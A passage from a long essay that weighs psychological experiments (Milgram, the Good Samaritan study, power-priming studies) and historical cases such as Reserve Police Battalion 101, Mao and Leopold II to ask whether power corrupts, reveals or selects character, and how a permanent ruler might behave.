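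Five of the eight students with time to spare (63%) offered some help, compared with ten of the 22 told to go straight over (45%) and one of the ten told they were late (10%). The groups were so small that the exact rates mean little, although the effect of hurry was statistically significant. Several students on their way to talk about the Good Samaritan stepped over the man.

In the study, 53% of the students preparing a talk on the parable helped, compared with 29% of the others. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but an experiment with only 40 students could easily have missed a real effect. The result therefore doesn't show that the topic of the talk made no difference, though people often retell the study that way. The students' questionnaire answers about their type of religious belief didn't predict who would help.

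The hurried students may still have cared about strangers. Some said afterwards that they hadn't realised at the time that the man might need help. Others had noticed, and arrived looking anxious. They were hurrying because the experimenter was counting on them, so Darley and Batson suggest that a conflict between helping the experimenter and helping the man explains their behaviour better than callousness does. Batson and other colleagues tested this in 1978 by varying how much the experimenter needed the participant. Those who were late for something important seldom stopped to help, while most of those late for something unimportant did.

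### Which findings have lasted

The most startling result in this literature has not held up well. In 1972 Alice Isen and Paula Levin reported that 88% of people who had just found a dime in a phone booth helped a woman pick up her papers, compared with 4% of those who hadn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) notes that the study had replication problems, though other experiments have also found that people in a good mood help more. According to *A plague on both your houses*, the most troubling effects, in which something trivial and morally irrelevant overrides personality, replicate poorly or not at all.

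The Stanford prison experiment of 1971 has also lost much of its credibility. Philip Zimbardo assigned young men to play guards or prisoners, and some of the guards became cruel. Macmillan Learning's *On the Reliability and Teaching of Psychological Science* recounts critics' claims that he stage-managed the result and that volunteers for a prison study may be unusually aggressive. Stephen Reicher and Alex Haslam set up another mock prison with the BBC and found that belonging to a powerful group doesn't necessarily corrupt people.

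The finding that people help less when others stand by is better supported, at least in the laboratory. In a 1969 experiment, 70% of participants who were alone went to help when they heard a woman apparently hurt herself in the next room. Only 7% did so when sitting with a stranger who ignored the noise. But real emergencies may be different. In 2019 Richard Philpot and colleagues analysed security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in three countries and found that at least one bystander intervened in 91% of them. On average, though, fewer than four of the roughly 16 people present stepped in.

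### How much character predicts

Doris has since put more weight on the general size of the effects than on individual experiments. Measures of personality typically correlate with what people do on a particular occasion at 0.3 or less, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect prediction. He thinks the correlation would be stronger if people had robust traits such as the virtues. Romero (2025), in *Character Trouble in Times of Metascientific Trouble*, is sympathetic but objects that calling 0.3 "small" or "medium" is fairly arbitrary. Romero thinks Doris's best argument is that character matters less, and situations more, than people expect, but supporting it would require measuring what people expect.

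Situations aren't overwhelmingly powerful either. In the seminary experiment, hurry correlated with helping at about 0.4 (ignoring the sign), a little more than the usual figure for personality. Doris chose this example because it was striking.

Weak correlations between single acts can also add up. If any two of a person's acts correlate at r, then the average of k acts should correlate with the average of another k acts at

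k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave American schoolchildren many different chances to cheat, lie or steal, and found a correlation of roughly 0.2 between their behaviour in one situation and in another. At that level, a single act of cheating is a poor guide to whether a child will cheat next time. But the correlation between two averages of 25 acts each would be about 0.86. People who have known someone for years can therefore be right about her character even though they would often be wrong about what she will do on a particular occasion.

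The formula assumes that the two sets of acts come from the same range of situations. After observing a politician in a democracy for thirty years, we may be able to predict quite accurately how she will behave over the next thirty, provided the country remains a democracy. We can predict much less about how she would behave if nobody could remove her from office.

### Milgram's shocks

In the early 1960s, Stanley Milgram told volunteers at Yale that they were helping to study how punishment affects learning. Each had to give another man an electric shock whenever he made a mistake, raising the voltage each time. The man was an actor who received no shocks. In what became the standard version, he demanded to be let out and eventually screamed, while an experimenter told the participant to continue. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 80% of participants went to at least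 270 volts, by which point the screams were agonised, and 65% went all the way to 450.

The 65% is famous, but it was only one result among many. Milgram's 1974 book *Obedience to Authority* gives these figures, among others:

| Version | Share who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Someone else gives the shocks while the participant does a minor task | 92.5% |
| Victim in another room (standard version) | 65% |
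| Victim in the same room | 40% |
| Participant must force the victim's hand onto a metal plate | 30% |
| Experimenter gives orders by telephone | about 21% |
| Two other "participants" (actors) refuse to go on | 10% |
| Participant chooses the voltage | 2.5% |
| Two experimenters give contradictory orders | 0% |

When participants in Milgram's obedience experiments were free to choose the shock level, hardly any used the highest, so most of those who obeyed can't have been sadists looking for an excuse. Many of them sweated, trembled and protested. They seem to have minded hurting the man, but not enough to defy the experimenter. Still, 35% of participants in the standard version refused to go on, and the situation alone can't explain why, since others in the same room with the same experimenter continued.

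Jerry Burger repeated part of Milgram's experiment and published the results in 2009. For ethical reasons, he stopped everyone after 150 volts, when the victim first demands to be released. In Milgram's standard version, about four in five of those who went past this point continued to the end. In Burger's version, 70% were willing to go past it, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants who scored high on a questionnaire about empathic concern expressed reluctance sooner, but they were no more likely to refuse. Empathy apparently made people feel worse about obeying without making them stop.

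Milgram thought that people under authority stop seeing themselves as responsible for what they do. Haslam and Reicher think instead that participants continued because they identified with the experimenter and believed the research was worthwhile. The experimenter had four set prompts for anyone who hesitated. One appealed to the needs of the experiment, and the last told participants they had no choice. In Burger's study, everyone who heard the last prompt refused to continue. Only people who had already resisted three times heard it, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. But in a later experiment with a different unpleasant task, Haslam, Reicher and Megan Birney gave different participants different prompts, and appeals to science again worked better than orders.

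Their explanation doesn't cover everyone. Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz studied interviews that Milgram's staff recorded straight after the sessions. Obedient participants said they hadn't thought the man was really being harmed more often than they said the research was important. Some were probably making excuses, but others may have seen through the deception, in which case the true rate of obedience was lower than Milgram reported.

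If Haslam and Reicher are even partly right, good motives can help produce terrible conduct. A ruler who wants her subjects to do something cruel could persuade decent people that it serves a noble purpose, and may not need to frighten them or find callous ones.

### Mixed traits

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Christian Miller thinks that most people do have character, but that it consists of mixed traits, which operate across many kinds of situation and are neither good enough to be virtues nor bad enough to be vices. A woman may be disposed to help when she feels sorry for someone or guilty about something, and also disposed not to help when she might embarrass herself. If she ignores a scream because a stranger beside her does, but helps at once when she is alone, she is being consistent, because she has the same wish to help and fear of embarrassment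 both times, and the stranger's presence determines which matters more. The psychologists John Sabini and Maury Silver had made a similar point in 2005, adding that people don't realise how strongly the fear of embarrassment affects them.

This view fits the evidence better than the claim that people are mostly virtuous or mostly vicious. Although on this view people are neither good nor bad, it still answers part of the question of whether they are fundamentally good. If concern for others is one of several motives in a mixed trait, and fairly ordinary pressures can defeat it, then most people care about others intrinsically, but not robustly enough to be fundamentally good.

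Miller's account leaves open how people with mixed traits would behave in conditions that nobody has tested. Of two such people, one might become very kind once free of embarrassment and time pressure, while the other might become cruel once free of witnesses. Most people are somewhere between saints and villains, but we can't infer from that which of these two they are more like.

### Reserve Police Battalion 101

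In July 1942, a battalion of about 500 German policemen received orders to kill the Jews of Józefów, a village in occupied Poland. Most were middle-aged men from Hamburg, too old for the army. Their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, was in tears that day. He offered to excuse any of the older men who didn't feel up to the task, and about a dozen accepted. The others rounded up the Jews, sent the men who could work to a camp, and shot about 1,500 people, most of them women, children and the elderly. By the end of 1943, the battalion had taken part in shooting at least 38,000 Jews and deporting 45,000 more to the death camp at Treblinka.

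In *Ordinary Men* (1992), Christopher Browning estimated that 10% to 20% of the men assigned to shoot at Józefów asked to be excused, slipped away or stopped during the day. He thought that over time a core of enthusiastic killers emerged, while a larger group killed when told to and a minority kept avoiding it. He drew on Milgram but gave most weight to the men's loyalty to one another. Anyone who refused left a horrible job to his comrades and risked looking weak. Reputation, part of the earlier rule for when people behave well, here encouraged the men to kill, because the people watching wanted them to.

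In *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996), Daniel Goldhagen argued that the men killed because they thought it was right. He believed that a murderous hatred of Jews was widespread in German culture, and he pointed to cruelty that nobody had ordered and to the policemen's souvenir photographs. Browning replied that the Nazi regime also found plenty of men to kill Poles, Soviet prisoners and disabled Germans. The battalion included 14 men from Luxembourg, who had grown up outside Germany and seem to have behaved much like the others, though the evidence about them is thin.

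Browning and Goldhagen both relied largely on interrogations from the 1960s, when the men had good reason to lie about their motives. Goldhagen set aside most statements in which the men excused themselves, and critics objected that this made the men look more uniformly willing than they were. Browning's account better explains why the men behaved differently from one another, since a shared ideology can't by itself explain why Trapp wept or why some men refused. But peer pressure doesn't explain gratuitous cruelty very well. Conviction and conformity probably reinforced each other.

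The historians agree that men could refuse without severe punishment, so fear for their lives doesn't explain why men complied. One lieutenant, Heinz Buchmann, refused from the start and got himself assigned to other duties. He later said that refusing was easier for him because he had a business in Hamburg and didn't need a police career. He may have been modest, but independence from the group does seem to have helped men act decently.

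If Browning is right, most of these men would not have harmed anyone in a different unit or a different decade. That is only modestly reassuring about the future, because a ruler can decide what kind of unit people serve in. If Goldhagen is right, the men were acting on their considered values, and giving them more power and freedom would have made matters worse.

### People who rescued Jews

Others risked their lives to save Jews. Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, has recognised about 28,000 rescuers, and many more must have gone unrecorded because they died or never spoke about what they did. *The Altruistic Personality* (1988), by Samuel and Pearl Oliner, compared interviews with 406 rescuers and 126 people who had lived in the same countries without rescuing anyone. Rescuers more often remembered parents who reasoned with them instead of hitting them, and who taught that moral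 obligations extend to everybody. These memories were some forty years old, and people known for courage may remember their parents kindly, but the pattern fits what Mencius would have expected.

The Oliners classified only about a third of the rescuers as first acting mainly out of compassion for the victims. About half first acted because a group or authority they respected, such as a church or the resistance, expected it of them. The rest acted on principle. Loyalty to a group therefore led many people to rescue victims, as it led Browning's policemen to murder.

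Opportunity also affected who rescued Jews. When Federico Varese and Meir Yaish reanalysed the Oliners' data in 2000, they found that nearly everyone who was asked for help agreed. Jews and their helpers presumably approached people they thought they could trust, so this doesn't mean that most Europeans would have agreed. But some people who never helped may never have been asked. Robert Braun later found that in the Netherlands, both Protestants and Catholics were more likely to rescue Jews where their own group was a local minority. He suggests that minorities sympathised more with another threatened group, and that their close-knit networks made it easier to hide people.

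The rescuers show that some people act from care or conscience even in extreme danger, but they were a tiny fraction of the population. Most people in occupied Europe neither killed Jews nor hid them, and it is hard to say how many of these bystanders cared but were afraid.

### Security and concern for outsiders

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue that humans evolved to adjust their concern for outsiders to their surroundings, rather than to be irredeemably tribal, as many people assume. Some water fleas grow a protective helmet only if they detect chemicals from predators when they are young. Similarly, on their account, people become hostile to outsiders when their surroundings suggest that outsiders are dangerous, for instance as carriers of disease, attackers, or competitors for scarce food. Where people are safe and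 have institutions that let strangers cooperate, that hostility weakens and they can more safely include outsiders.

False signs of danger can set off the same response in people who are safe, as when a politician compares immigrants to vermin. Security therefore helps only if people feel secure.

The main survey evidence comes from the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, who used the World Values Survey, conducted in around a hundred countries since 1981. People in richer and safer countries tend to be more trusting, more tolerant of homosexuality and more supportive of equality for women. Inglehart thought that security matters most while people are growing up. In Western Europe, those who grew up after the Second World War had different priorities from their elders and largely kept those priorities as they aged.

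Critics have questioned both the measurements and the causes. José Alemán and Dwayne Woods argued in 2016 that the survey questions don't measure the same values in different countries, which makes the rankings unreliable. Rich countries also differ from poor ones in education, religion and political history, and some oil-rich Gulf states are wealthy and secure but not especially tolerant. People can also tell an interviewer they wouldn't mind a foreign neighbour without giving anything up, and rich countries as a group give well under 1% of their national income in foreign aid.

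In 2016 Michal Bauer and colleagues reviewed studies from several countries that had been through wars. People more affected by the violence tended to cooperate more and take a larger part in community life, but mainly with members of their own group. This fits Buchanan and Powell's theory fairly well, but is harder to square with Mencius's expectation that fear drives most people to crime, unless the fear comes with hunger and the collapse of the community.

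The theory predicts that in a secure future concern for outsiders will gradually widen, especially among people who have always been secure, but it doesn't predict how strong that concern will be. Security alone is probably not enough, since many slaveholders were rich and safe and remained slaveholders. If the future brings war, scarcity or epidemics, the theory predicts that people will be loyal to their own side and harsh towards everyone else, and that some of the inclusiveness of the past two centuries will disappear. This loss could also happen much faster than concern widens, because a frightening year can alarm people of every age, while on Inglehart's account a tolerant generation takes decades to grow up.

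On this view, many people's concern for outsiders is sincere but not fundamental, because it depends on feeling safe. A ruler whom nobody can remove would meet that condition if she knew she was safe. If she expected a coup every year, the theory predicts that she would be suspicious and cruel towards anyone she counted as an outsider, however kind she had been before she took power.

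## Whether power corrupts, reveals or selects

Fear of a coup may make a ruler cruel, but many people think power alone would. In an 1887 letter, the historian Lord Acton wrote that "power tends to corrupt, and absolute power corrupts absolutely". Robert Caro, who has spent decades writing about President Lyndon Johnson, prefers to say that power reveals, because a man seeking power has to hide things that he can stop hiding once he has it. Acton also wrote in his letter that great men are almost always bad men. If he was right, one reason might be that bad men are more likely to seek power and win it.

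| | What happens | What would be evidence for it | What to expect from a ruler chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power corrupts | Her motives get worse | She treats people worse even where her power makes no difference, or after she has lost it | She deteriorates much as other rulers have |
| Power reveals | Her motives stay the same, but less holds them back | Her behaviour changes as soon as the constraints go, and changes back when they return | She acts on whatever motives ordinary people have |
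| Power selects | Bad people are more likely to get it | People who seek or win power are already worse than others beforehand | She is better than most rulers have been |

Power could corrupt, reveal and select all at once. Benson-Tilsen asks whether humanity would like the result if one person ruled everything. The answer may depend on how that person comes to power, which the question doesn't specify. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a third of all dictators have been monstrous. If dictators start out like everybody else and power only reveals them, then about a third of the population would be monstrous in their place. But if monstrous people are ten times as likely as others to become dictators, they could supply about a third of the dictators while making up only 5% of the population (5 × 10 = 50, against 95 for everyone else). A lottery would then produce a monstrous ruler only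 one time in twenty.

Researchers can rule out selection by assigning power at random. Telling whether power changed someone's motives or only let them act on motives they already had is much harder. A minister who starts taking bribes may have become greedier, or may always have been willing but never been offered one. Even a ruler whose motives never changed could behave steadily worse, and so appear to have been corrupted, because rulers often get rid of the rivals, judges and newspapers that restrain them one at a time.

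### Evil or indifferent

Wei Dai, who suspects that altruism is a mask, asked in the same 2024 discussion why "power reveals" isn't at least as true as "power corrupts". He roughly defined an evil person as someone willing to make others suffer a great deal to achieve their own goals, without a plausible justification such as justice. People would be good, in his sense, if most of them would refuse to do this because they care about others as an end.

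Dai asked Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, why he had written that most humans are not evil. Barnett replied that "evil" normally refers to something extraordinary, close to hurting people for its own sake. He thinks most of the harm people do is a by-product of getting something harmless in itself, as when they eat meat, or comes from not wanting to help, as when they give nothing to the poor. Dai answered that most of the people we call evil think they are serving a greater good or want to gain or keep power. He said we would call someone who killed thousands of people to stay in office evil, not just selfish.

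Much of this disagreement is about the word "evil". Suppose a ruler lets a province starve because she wants its grain for her army. Dai would call her evil and Barnett's definition would not, but both could expect the same famine. Barnett's own example comes close to meeting Dai's definition. If animals count as "others", people who buy factory-farmed meat accept a great deal of suffering for a fairly small benefit, and they have no unusual power.

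Still, the difference between cruelty and indifference matters for the long run. An indifferent ruler has no reason to refuse a harmless substitute that serves her equally well, so better technology or greater wealth might end much of the harm she does. A sadist would refuse the substitute because he wants others to suffer. "Indifferent" also poorly describes the people Dai mentions who believe they are serving a greater good. A zealot may care intensely about humanity and kill for that reason, and greater wealth would only make it easier for him to do so.

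Barnett and Dai also differ over which facts are relevant. Barnett looks mainly at what ordinary people buy, while Dai looks at what people did once they had secured power.

### Mao and the early party

Dai's example is the Chinese Communist Party. Chen Duxiu, one of its founders, had earlier called for "Mr. Science" and "Mr. Democracy" to replace Confucius. According to New Politics, tens of thousands of patriotic and left-wing intellectuals set out for the party's base at Yan'an in the late 1930s, many of them believing its promise of a democratic revolution. In 1958 Mao Zedong, by then in power, joked to the party elite about China's first emperor, who was said to have buried 460 scholars. Mao boasted that "we have buried forty-six thousand", in the translation in China Heritage's *China’s Heart of Darkness*. The famine that followed his Great Leap Forward, a drive to industrialise the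 countryside, killed tens of millions of people. Mao's colleagues were also at risk, including Liu Shaoqi, China's head of state until 1968, who died the next year on the floor of a cold cell, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books.

The dates don't fit very well with the idea that power revealed Mao's character, although it certainly looks that way. In 1919, at 25, he argued against a bloody revolution on the grounds that people who overthrow oppression by oppressing others end up with oppression. By the end of 1920 he had decided that peaceful methods wouldn't work, and in 1927, more than twenty years before he ruled China, he wrote approvingly of peasants who terrorised their landlords. Perhaps he never meant what he wrote in 1919. In his student notes on an ethics textbook, he had already rejected the idea that an act must be aimed at benefiting others to be moral. But he may also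 have been a sincere young man who argued himself into accepting terror, in which case power let him act on a much larger scale but neither corrupted nor revealed him.

Mao's power also made people less willing to tell him the truth. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Great Leap in 1959, Mao purged him, officials went on reporting false harvest figures, and the famine got worse. A ruler who doesn't hear bad news can do enormous harm even if her motives are no worse than before she took office.

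Selection explains part of the party's history too. ChinaFile's *The CCP's Culture of Fear* distinguishes members who joined out of idealism in the early years from those who joined out of self-interest after the mid-1950s, when membership had become useful. The party also drove out some of its idealists, including the journalist Liu Binyan, whom it labelled a "Rightist" in 1957. But self-interested latecomers can't explain the worst decisions, because most of the men who launched the Great Leap Forward had joined when membership could easily have got them killed.

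The idea of a mask also implies that looking altruistic helped the party gain power. *Frank Dikötter on the Rise of the Party* (China Books Review, 2026) casts some doubt on this. It quotes the historian as saying that the party had about as much popular appeal as "an obscure religious sect". If he is right, the Communists can't have won China through goodwill, though goodwill may well have won them the young people who walked to Yan'an.

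### Leaders who divide money

A single life like Mao's can't show whether power corrupts, reveals or selects, because he sought power, gained it and grew older while holding it. Experimenters can at least choose who gets power. Sturm and Antonakis (2014), in *Interpersonal Power*, define power as the discretion and the means to enforce one's will over others asymmetrically. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, therefore varied how many people a leader controlled and how many options she had.

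In their first study, they randomly made 162 business students in Switzerland leaders of other students in the room. By default, a leader with one follower received 220 points and the follower 190, and the points were worth real money. The leader could give up 10 points to raise the follower's pay by 20, or gain 50 points at a cost of 60 to the follower. Some leaders had three followers instead of one, and some had another option, which gained the leader 150 points and cost the followers 180 in total. Every selfish option therefore destroyed more than it gained. The estimated chance that a leader would choose a selfish option was:

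| | One follower | Three followers |
|---|---|---|
| Three options | 39% | 61% |
| Four options | 59% | 78% |

The second study had 168 leaders and ran for 15 rounds. Before anyone knew who would lead, the researchers asked all participants what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3% endorsed the selfish option. They announced the results to everyone. All the leaders began with one follower. After five rounds, 72 of them got two more followers, and five rounds later those 72 also got the very selfish option. The other 96 carried on as before.

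Among the leaders who hadn't endorsed selfishness beforehand, 46.8% of those with little power never chose a selfish option in the last ten rounds, compared with 19.4% of those who gained power. Leaders who scored high on a personality test for honesty made fewer selfish choices at the start, but gaining power affected them about as much as it did the others. The effect was stronger in leaders with high testosterone, but that result comes from very few people and needs to be repeated.

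Since the researchers assigned power at random, selection can't explain these results, but it is less clear that power corrupted anyone. In the second study, a leader with one follower could gain 50 points by taking 60 from that person. With three followers, she could gain the same 50 by taking only 20 from each. The extra option then tripled what she could gain. Each increase in power also increased the gain from selfishness or spread the harm across more people, and a leader might well respond to that even if her motives stayed the same. In terms of the rule v + p·r ≥ c, the experiment may have changed c but not v.

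Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019), in *Does power corrupt the mind?*, varied the same two kinds of power and found that leaders with more followers reasoned about moral issues in a less principled way. This is closer to corruption in the strict sense, because it suggests that power changed the leaders themselves. But someone about to take other people's money has a reason to find principles less convincing, so the worse reasoning could be an excuse for selfishness rather than its cause.

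### People who only feel powerful

In most experiments on power, psychologists ask people to remember a time when they had power, rather than giving them any. They hope that remembering it will make people think and act as powerful people do.

*Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012), by Katherine DeCelles and colleagues, is the best-known study of this kind supporting the view that power reveals. The researchers first measured people's moral identity, meaning how important traits such as being caring, fair and generous were to their sense of themselves. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Power Corrupts*, 102 students then wrote about either a time they had felt powerful or an ordinary day. Each could then take up to ten points from a pool of 500 that they believed they shared with others. More points meant a better chance of winning $100, but if people took too many in total, nobody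 would win.

Students who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points, whether their moral identity was weak or strong. Among students who had remembered being powerful, those with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 points and those with a strong one took about 5.5. The feeling of power seems to have brought out a difference that was already there. A survey of 173 working adults found a similar pattern in how often they said they cheated their employers, though they may not have answered honestly.

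If this is right, a ruler's moral identity would be worth knowing before she took office. But the difference in the laboratory was only about a point in either direction, and the students were only remembering having power. Other studies that used memories of power have been hard to replicate. In 2006 Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked people to draw a capital E on their own foreheads. Those who had recalled having power were more likely to draw it so that it looked correct to them but backwards to anyone facing them. The researchers took this as a sign that power makes people worse at seeing other points of view. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* reports that a large replication, *Many Labs 3*, found no evidence of the effect. *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1* (Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk, 2017) found a weak trend in the expected direction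 among Americans online but not in its other two samples.

*Replication of Study 1 in “Differentiating Social and Personal Power”* repeated another well-known experiment with 295 participants, compared with 113 in the 2009 original. The experiment distinguished power over others from freedom from others' influence. The replication recovered only part of one of the two main findings, and the effect was much smaller. Galinsky and others have defended the method, which asks people to recall a moment when they had power. Lammers, Dubois and colleagues (2017), in *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power*, argue that its effects depend on how easily people can recall such a moment. If so, the method sometimes fails to make people feel powerful, so it isn't much use for predicting what a ruler would do.

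Attempts to combine this research have produced different results. Zhu, He and Sun (2024), in *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, pooled 106 results from 48 papers with 14,871 participants, and found that a temporary sense of power had no significant overall effect on how much people helped others. When others could see the help, however, people who felt powerful helped considerably more than those who didn't (by about three-quarters of a standard deviation). When nobody could see it, they seemed to help less, though chance could explain that difference. These averages may not be reliable, because only 23 results clearly involved either visible or unseen help, and some effects in the paper's tables lie outside their own margins of error. If the averages do hold up, they suggest that power makes people keener to look good, which would do little to stop a ruler from harming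 people in secret.

Zhang and Wei (2023) combined 132 samples and found that power is associated with more unethical behaviour, while status, the respect a person gets from others, is associated with less. Yet in *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (2025), participants in powerful roles were more willing than those in high-status roles to help somebody or prevent harm when doing so would hurt their own reputation. These findings are easier to reconcile if power makes people care less about what others think of them, since fear of disapproval may keep some people from cheating and others from speaking up for a victim.

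This fits the leading psychological theory of power, according to which powerful people pay more attention to rewards and less to threats, and act with less restraint. *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), a meta-analysis of 813 samples with nearly 270,000 participants, found the theory well supported. Less restraint is roughly what one would expect if power reveals character, but the theory doesn't specify what most people are restraining.

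### Who wants the job

The Indian and Danish evidence on selection comes from students who hadn't yet entered public service. In a study published in 2017, the economists Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang had more than 600 university students in Bangalore play a version of the die game, with 42 private rolls each. About a third reported totals so high that an honest person would reach them less than one time in a hundred. The students who appeared to cheat more were more likely to want a government job. Hanna and Wang also gave the task to government nurses. Those who appeared to cheat were more likely to be fraudulently absent from work, so cheating in the game seems to reflect how people behave outside it.

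Sebastian Barfort and colleagues ran a similar test with students in Denmark, one of the least corrupt countries in the world, and reported the opposite result in 2019. The more honest students wanted to work in the public sector, while the dishonest ones cared more about money and preferred better-paid private jobs. The researchers concluded that raising public salaries in Denmark would attract more dishonest applicants.

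There seems to be no general rule that bad people seek office, and who applies seems to depend on what the office offers. An Indian official may have opportunities to take bribes that a Danish one lacks. Absolute power offers more than any ministry could, so it would presumably attract greedy people, people who enjoy dominating others, zealots and some altruists. Psychopathy is rare in the general population, but it could be much more common among would-be dictators.

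People who want office also have to win it and keep it. Katharina Janezic and Aina Gallego included a test of honesty in a survey of 816 Spanish mayors, which they reported in 2020. At the end, each mayor tossed a coin in private, and those who said it landed on heads would receive a detailed report of the results. About 68% said heads. If half the coins landed on heads, about 36% of the mayors whose coins landed on tails lied. Mayors who reported tails were also less likely to win re-election. This doesn't show that lying helped the others win, and the study had no comparison group of ordinary citizens. But the mayors who lied did so for a survey report, in a democracy with a free press. Seizing absolute power would usually require much worse acts, and people who couldn't bring themselves to commit them would drop out along the way.

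A lottery avoids both kinds of selection, as long as the winner can't sell the prize and nobody can fix the draw. But it would also remove whatever good selection there is, such as voters' preference for candidates who seem competent or kind.

### Sudden money

Researchers can't give people a dictator's power, but they can give them money, which also makes them freer to do as they like. In Ryan Dwyer's study, people who received $10,000 each used most of it to benefit others, even when they had to keep their spending private. This is encouraging evidence that people don't turn selfish as soon as they can afford to. But the money came from generous strangers, and many people would feel that they ought to pass some of it on, whereas a ruler who fought her way to power may feel that she has earned everything she has.

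James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Jan Stoop compared people who had been rich or poor for some time. They deliberately misdelivered envelopes to homes in a Dutch city. Each envelope visibly contained either cash or a payment slip that only the addressee could use. Rich households returned the envelopes much more often. But poor households were under more financial pressure, especially late in the month, and once the economists accounted for this, they found no difference in how much rich and poor cared about the addressee.

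On that reading, wealth made it easier to be honest without making people's motives better or worse. A larger body of research has found something similar. *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial, according to large meta-analysis* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports that people of higher social class are on average slightly more likely to be generous or cooperative. So a ruler who has everything she needs may have less reason to steal. But money isn't the same as power over people, and nobody in these studies could use what they received to hurt someone who stood in their way.

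### Leopold II in Belgium and the Congo

Leopold II became king of the Belgians in 1865. Under the constitution, none of his official acts took effect without a minister's signature, and the ministers needed parliament's support. During his reign Belgium restricted child labour and gave every adult man the vote, with extra votes for the better off.

In 1885 Leopold also became sovereign of the Congo Free State, a territory more than seventy times the size of Belgium, which belonged to him personally and not to his country. He governed it by decree, without a parliament, and never went there. His agents, and the companies to which he granted land, forced villagers to collect wild rubber. Soldiers held women hostage until their husbands brought in enough rubber, burned villages that resisted, and cut off the hands of the dead, and sometimes of the living, to prove to their officers that they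 hadn't wasted bullets. The writer Adam Hochschild popularised an estimate that the population fell by about ten million, much of it through disease and hunger. Nobody had taken a census, and some historians put the loss far lower or think any figure is a guess.

Leopold ruled both Belgium and the Congo for 23 years. If power had simply turned him into a worse man, he should have become worse in Brussels too. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita argues that Leopold ruled the two places differently because he needed the support of different people. In Belgium he had to keep a broad public reasonably content, while in the Congo he only had to pay his officers and soldiers. In this he resembles Nora, who was honest only while it benefited her.

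Belgium's reforms are better evidence about its parliament than about King Leopold, who couldn't have stopped most of them. His Congolese subjects, unlike his Belgian ones, were black and far away, so racism and distance may explain much of the difference in treatment that Bueno de Mesquita attributes to the constitution. The constitution did still limit Leopold's power over the Belgians, so we don't know how he would have treated them without it.

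Selection also mattered. Leopold inherited the Belgian throne, but he spent some twenty years looking for a colony. As a prince he had admired the Dutch for the profits they made from forced labour in Java, and he later tried to get the Philippines from Spain. He had these motives well before he ruled the Congo, so his case is better evidence that power reveals character and attracts people who intend to exploit it than that it corrupts.

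He was plainly evil by Dai's definition, and he also fits Barnett's description of harm as a by-product. There is no sign that he enjoyed the suffering, and he is even said to have objected to cutting off hands because he needed them for work. He wanted the revenue, some of which he spent on monuments in Belgium. When reports of atrocities reached Europe, he paid for a press campaign to deny them.

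### Rulers who gave power up

Some rulers have voluntarily given up power, so not everybody with Leopold's opportunities behaves as he did. George Washington resigned as commander of a victorious army in 1783, when he might have tried to make himself king, and left the presidency after two terms. In 1998, Jigme Singye Wangchuck, the king of Bhutan, gave parliament the power to remove him. He then had a democratic constitution drafted, although many of his subjects didn't want one, and abdicated in 2006.

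Yet giving up power doesn't prove that a ruler cares about everyone under it. The Roman dictator Sulla retired voluntarily around 79 BCE, after publishing lists of his enemies for anyone to kill. In the early 1990s, while Jigme Singye Wangchuck ruled Bhutan, around 100,000 of its Nepali-speaking inhabitants fled or were driven out. Washington kept people in slavery until he died, and tried for years to recover Ona Judge, a young woman who had escaped from his household. Unlike the citizens over whom he gave up power, the people he enslaved could do very little to resist him. His will ordered that the people he owned be freed, but only once he and his wife no longer needed them.

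These rulers at least show that power doesn't make everyone cling to it. We can't infer from them how common such people are, since hardly anyone gets the chance to give up power and those who do are not a random sample. The rulers also had something to gain. Washington became one of the most admired men in the world by stepping down, and a king who accepts a constitution may be protecting his family from a revolution.

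None of the people described here had power that was both absolute and permanent. The most powerful leaders in the second Swiss study controlled the pay of three fellow students for ten rounds, under rules the researchers set. Leopold had to give up the Congo in 1908, after campaigners turned foreign governments and much of Belgian opinion against him. Mao needed generals who would obey him, and he died at 82. A ruler whom nobody could remove, and who might live for centuries, would not need allies or fear a successor. Perhaps she would become kinder once she felt safe, or perhaps she would care a little less about others each decade. We can't tell which, because no experiment or ruler's life has lasted long enough.

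## How wealth and competition change the weight of small motives

A ruler whom nobody could remove might also own far more than she could use. If technology keeps making people richer, ordinary citizens could eventually own that much too. Most people seem to care a little about strangers and much more about themselves and their families. But there may be a limit to how much people want for themselves, so if they were rich enough, most of their resources might go to strangers.

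### A person with more than she needs

Suppose a person has wealth W, spends x of it on herself and gives the remaining W − x to others. Let her satisfaction be

s·ln(x) + b·(W − x)

where s is the weight she puts on her own consumption and b is the weight she puts on what others receive. The logarithm, ln, means that doubling her own spending always adds the same amount of satisfaction, so going from 1,000 to 2,000 is worth no more to her than going from 100 to 200. What others receive doesn't lose value to her in this way.

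The next unit she spends on herself is worth s/x, and the next unit she gives away is worth b. She therefore spends on herself until s/x falls to b, at x = s/b, and gives away the rest. If s = 1 and b = 0.001, she stops spending on herself at 1,000 units.

| Wealth | Spends on herself | Gives away | Share given away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 0 | 0% |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 999,000 | 99.9% |

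Observers would think she cared about nobody else when she had 500, and might call her a saint when she had a million, but her motives are the same throughout. Even the strength of her kindness doesn't matter much. If b were ten times smaller, she would keep 10,000 and still give away 99% of a million.

### What could break the result

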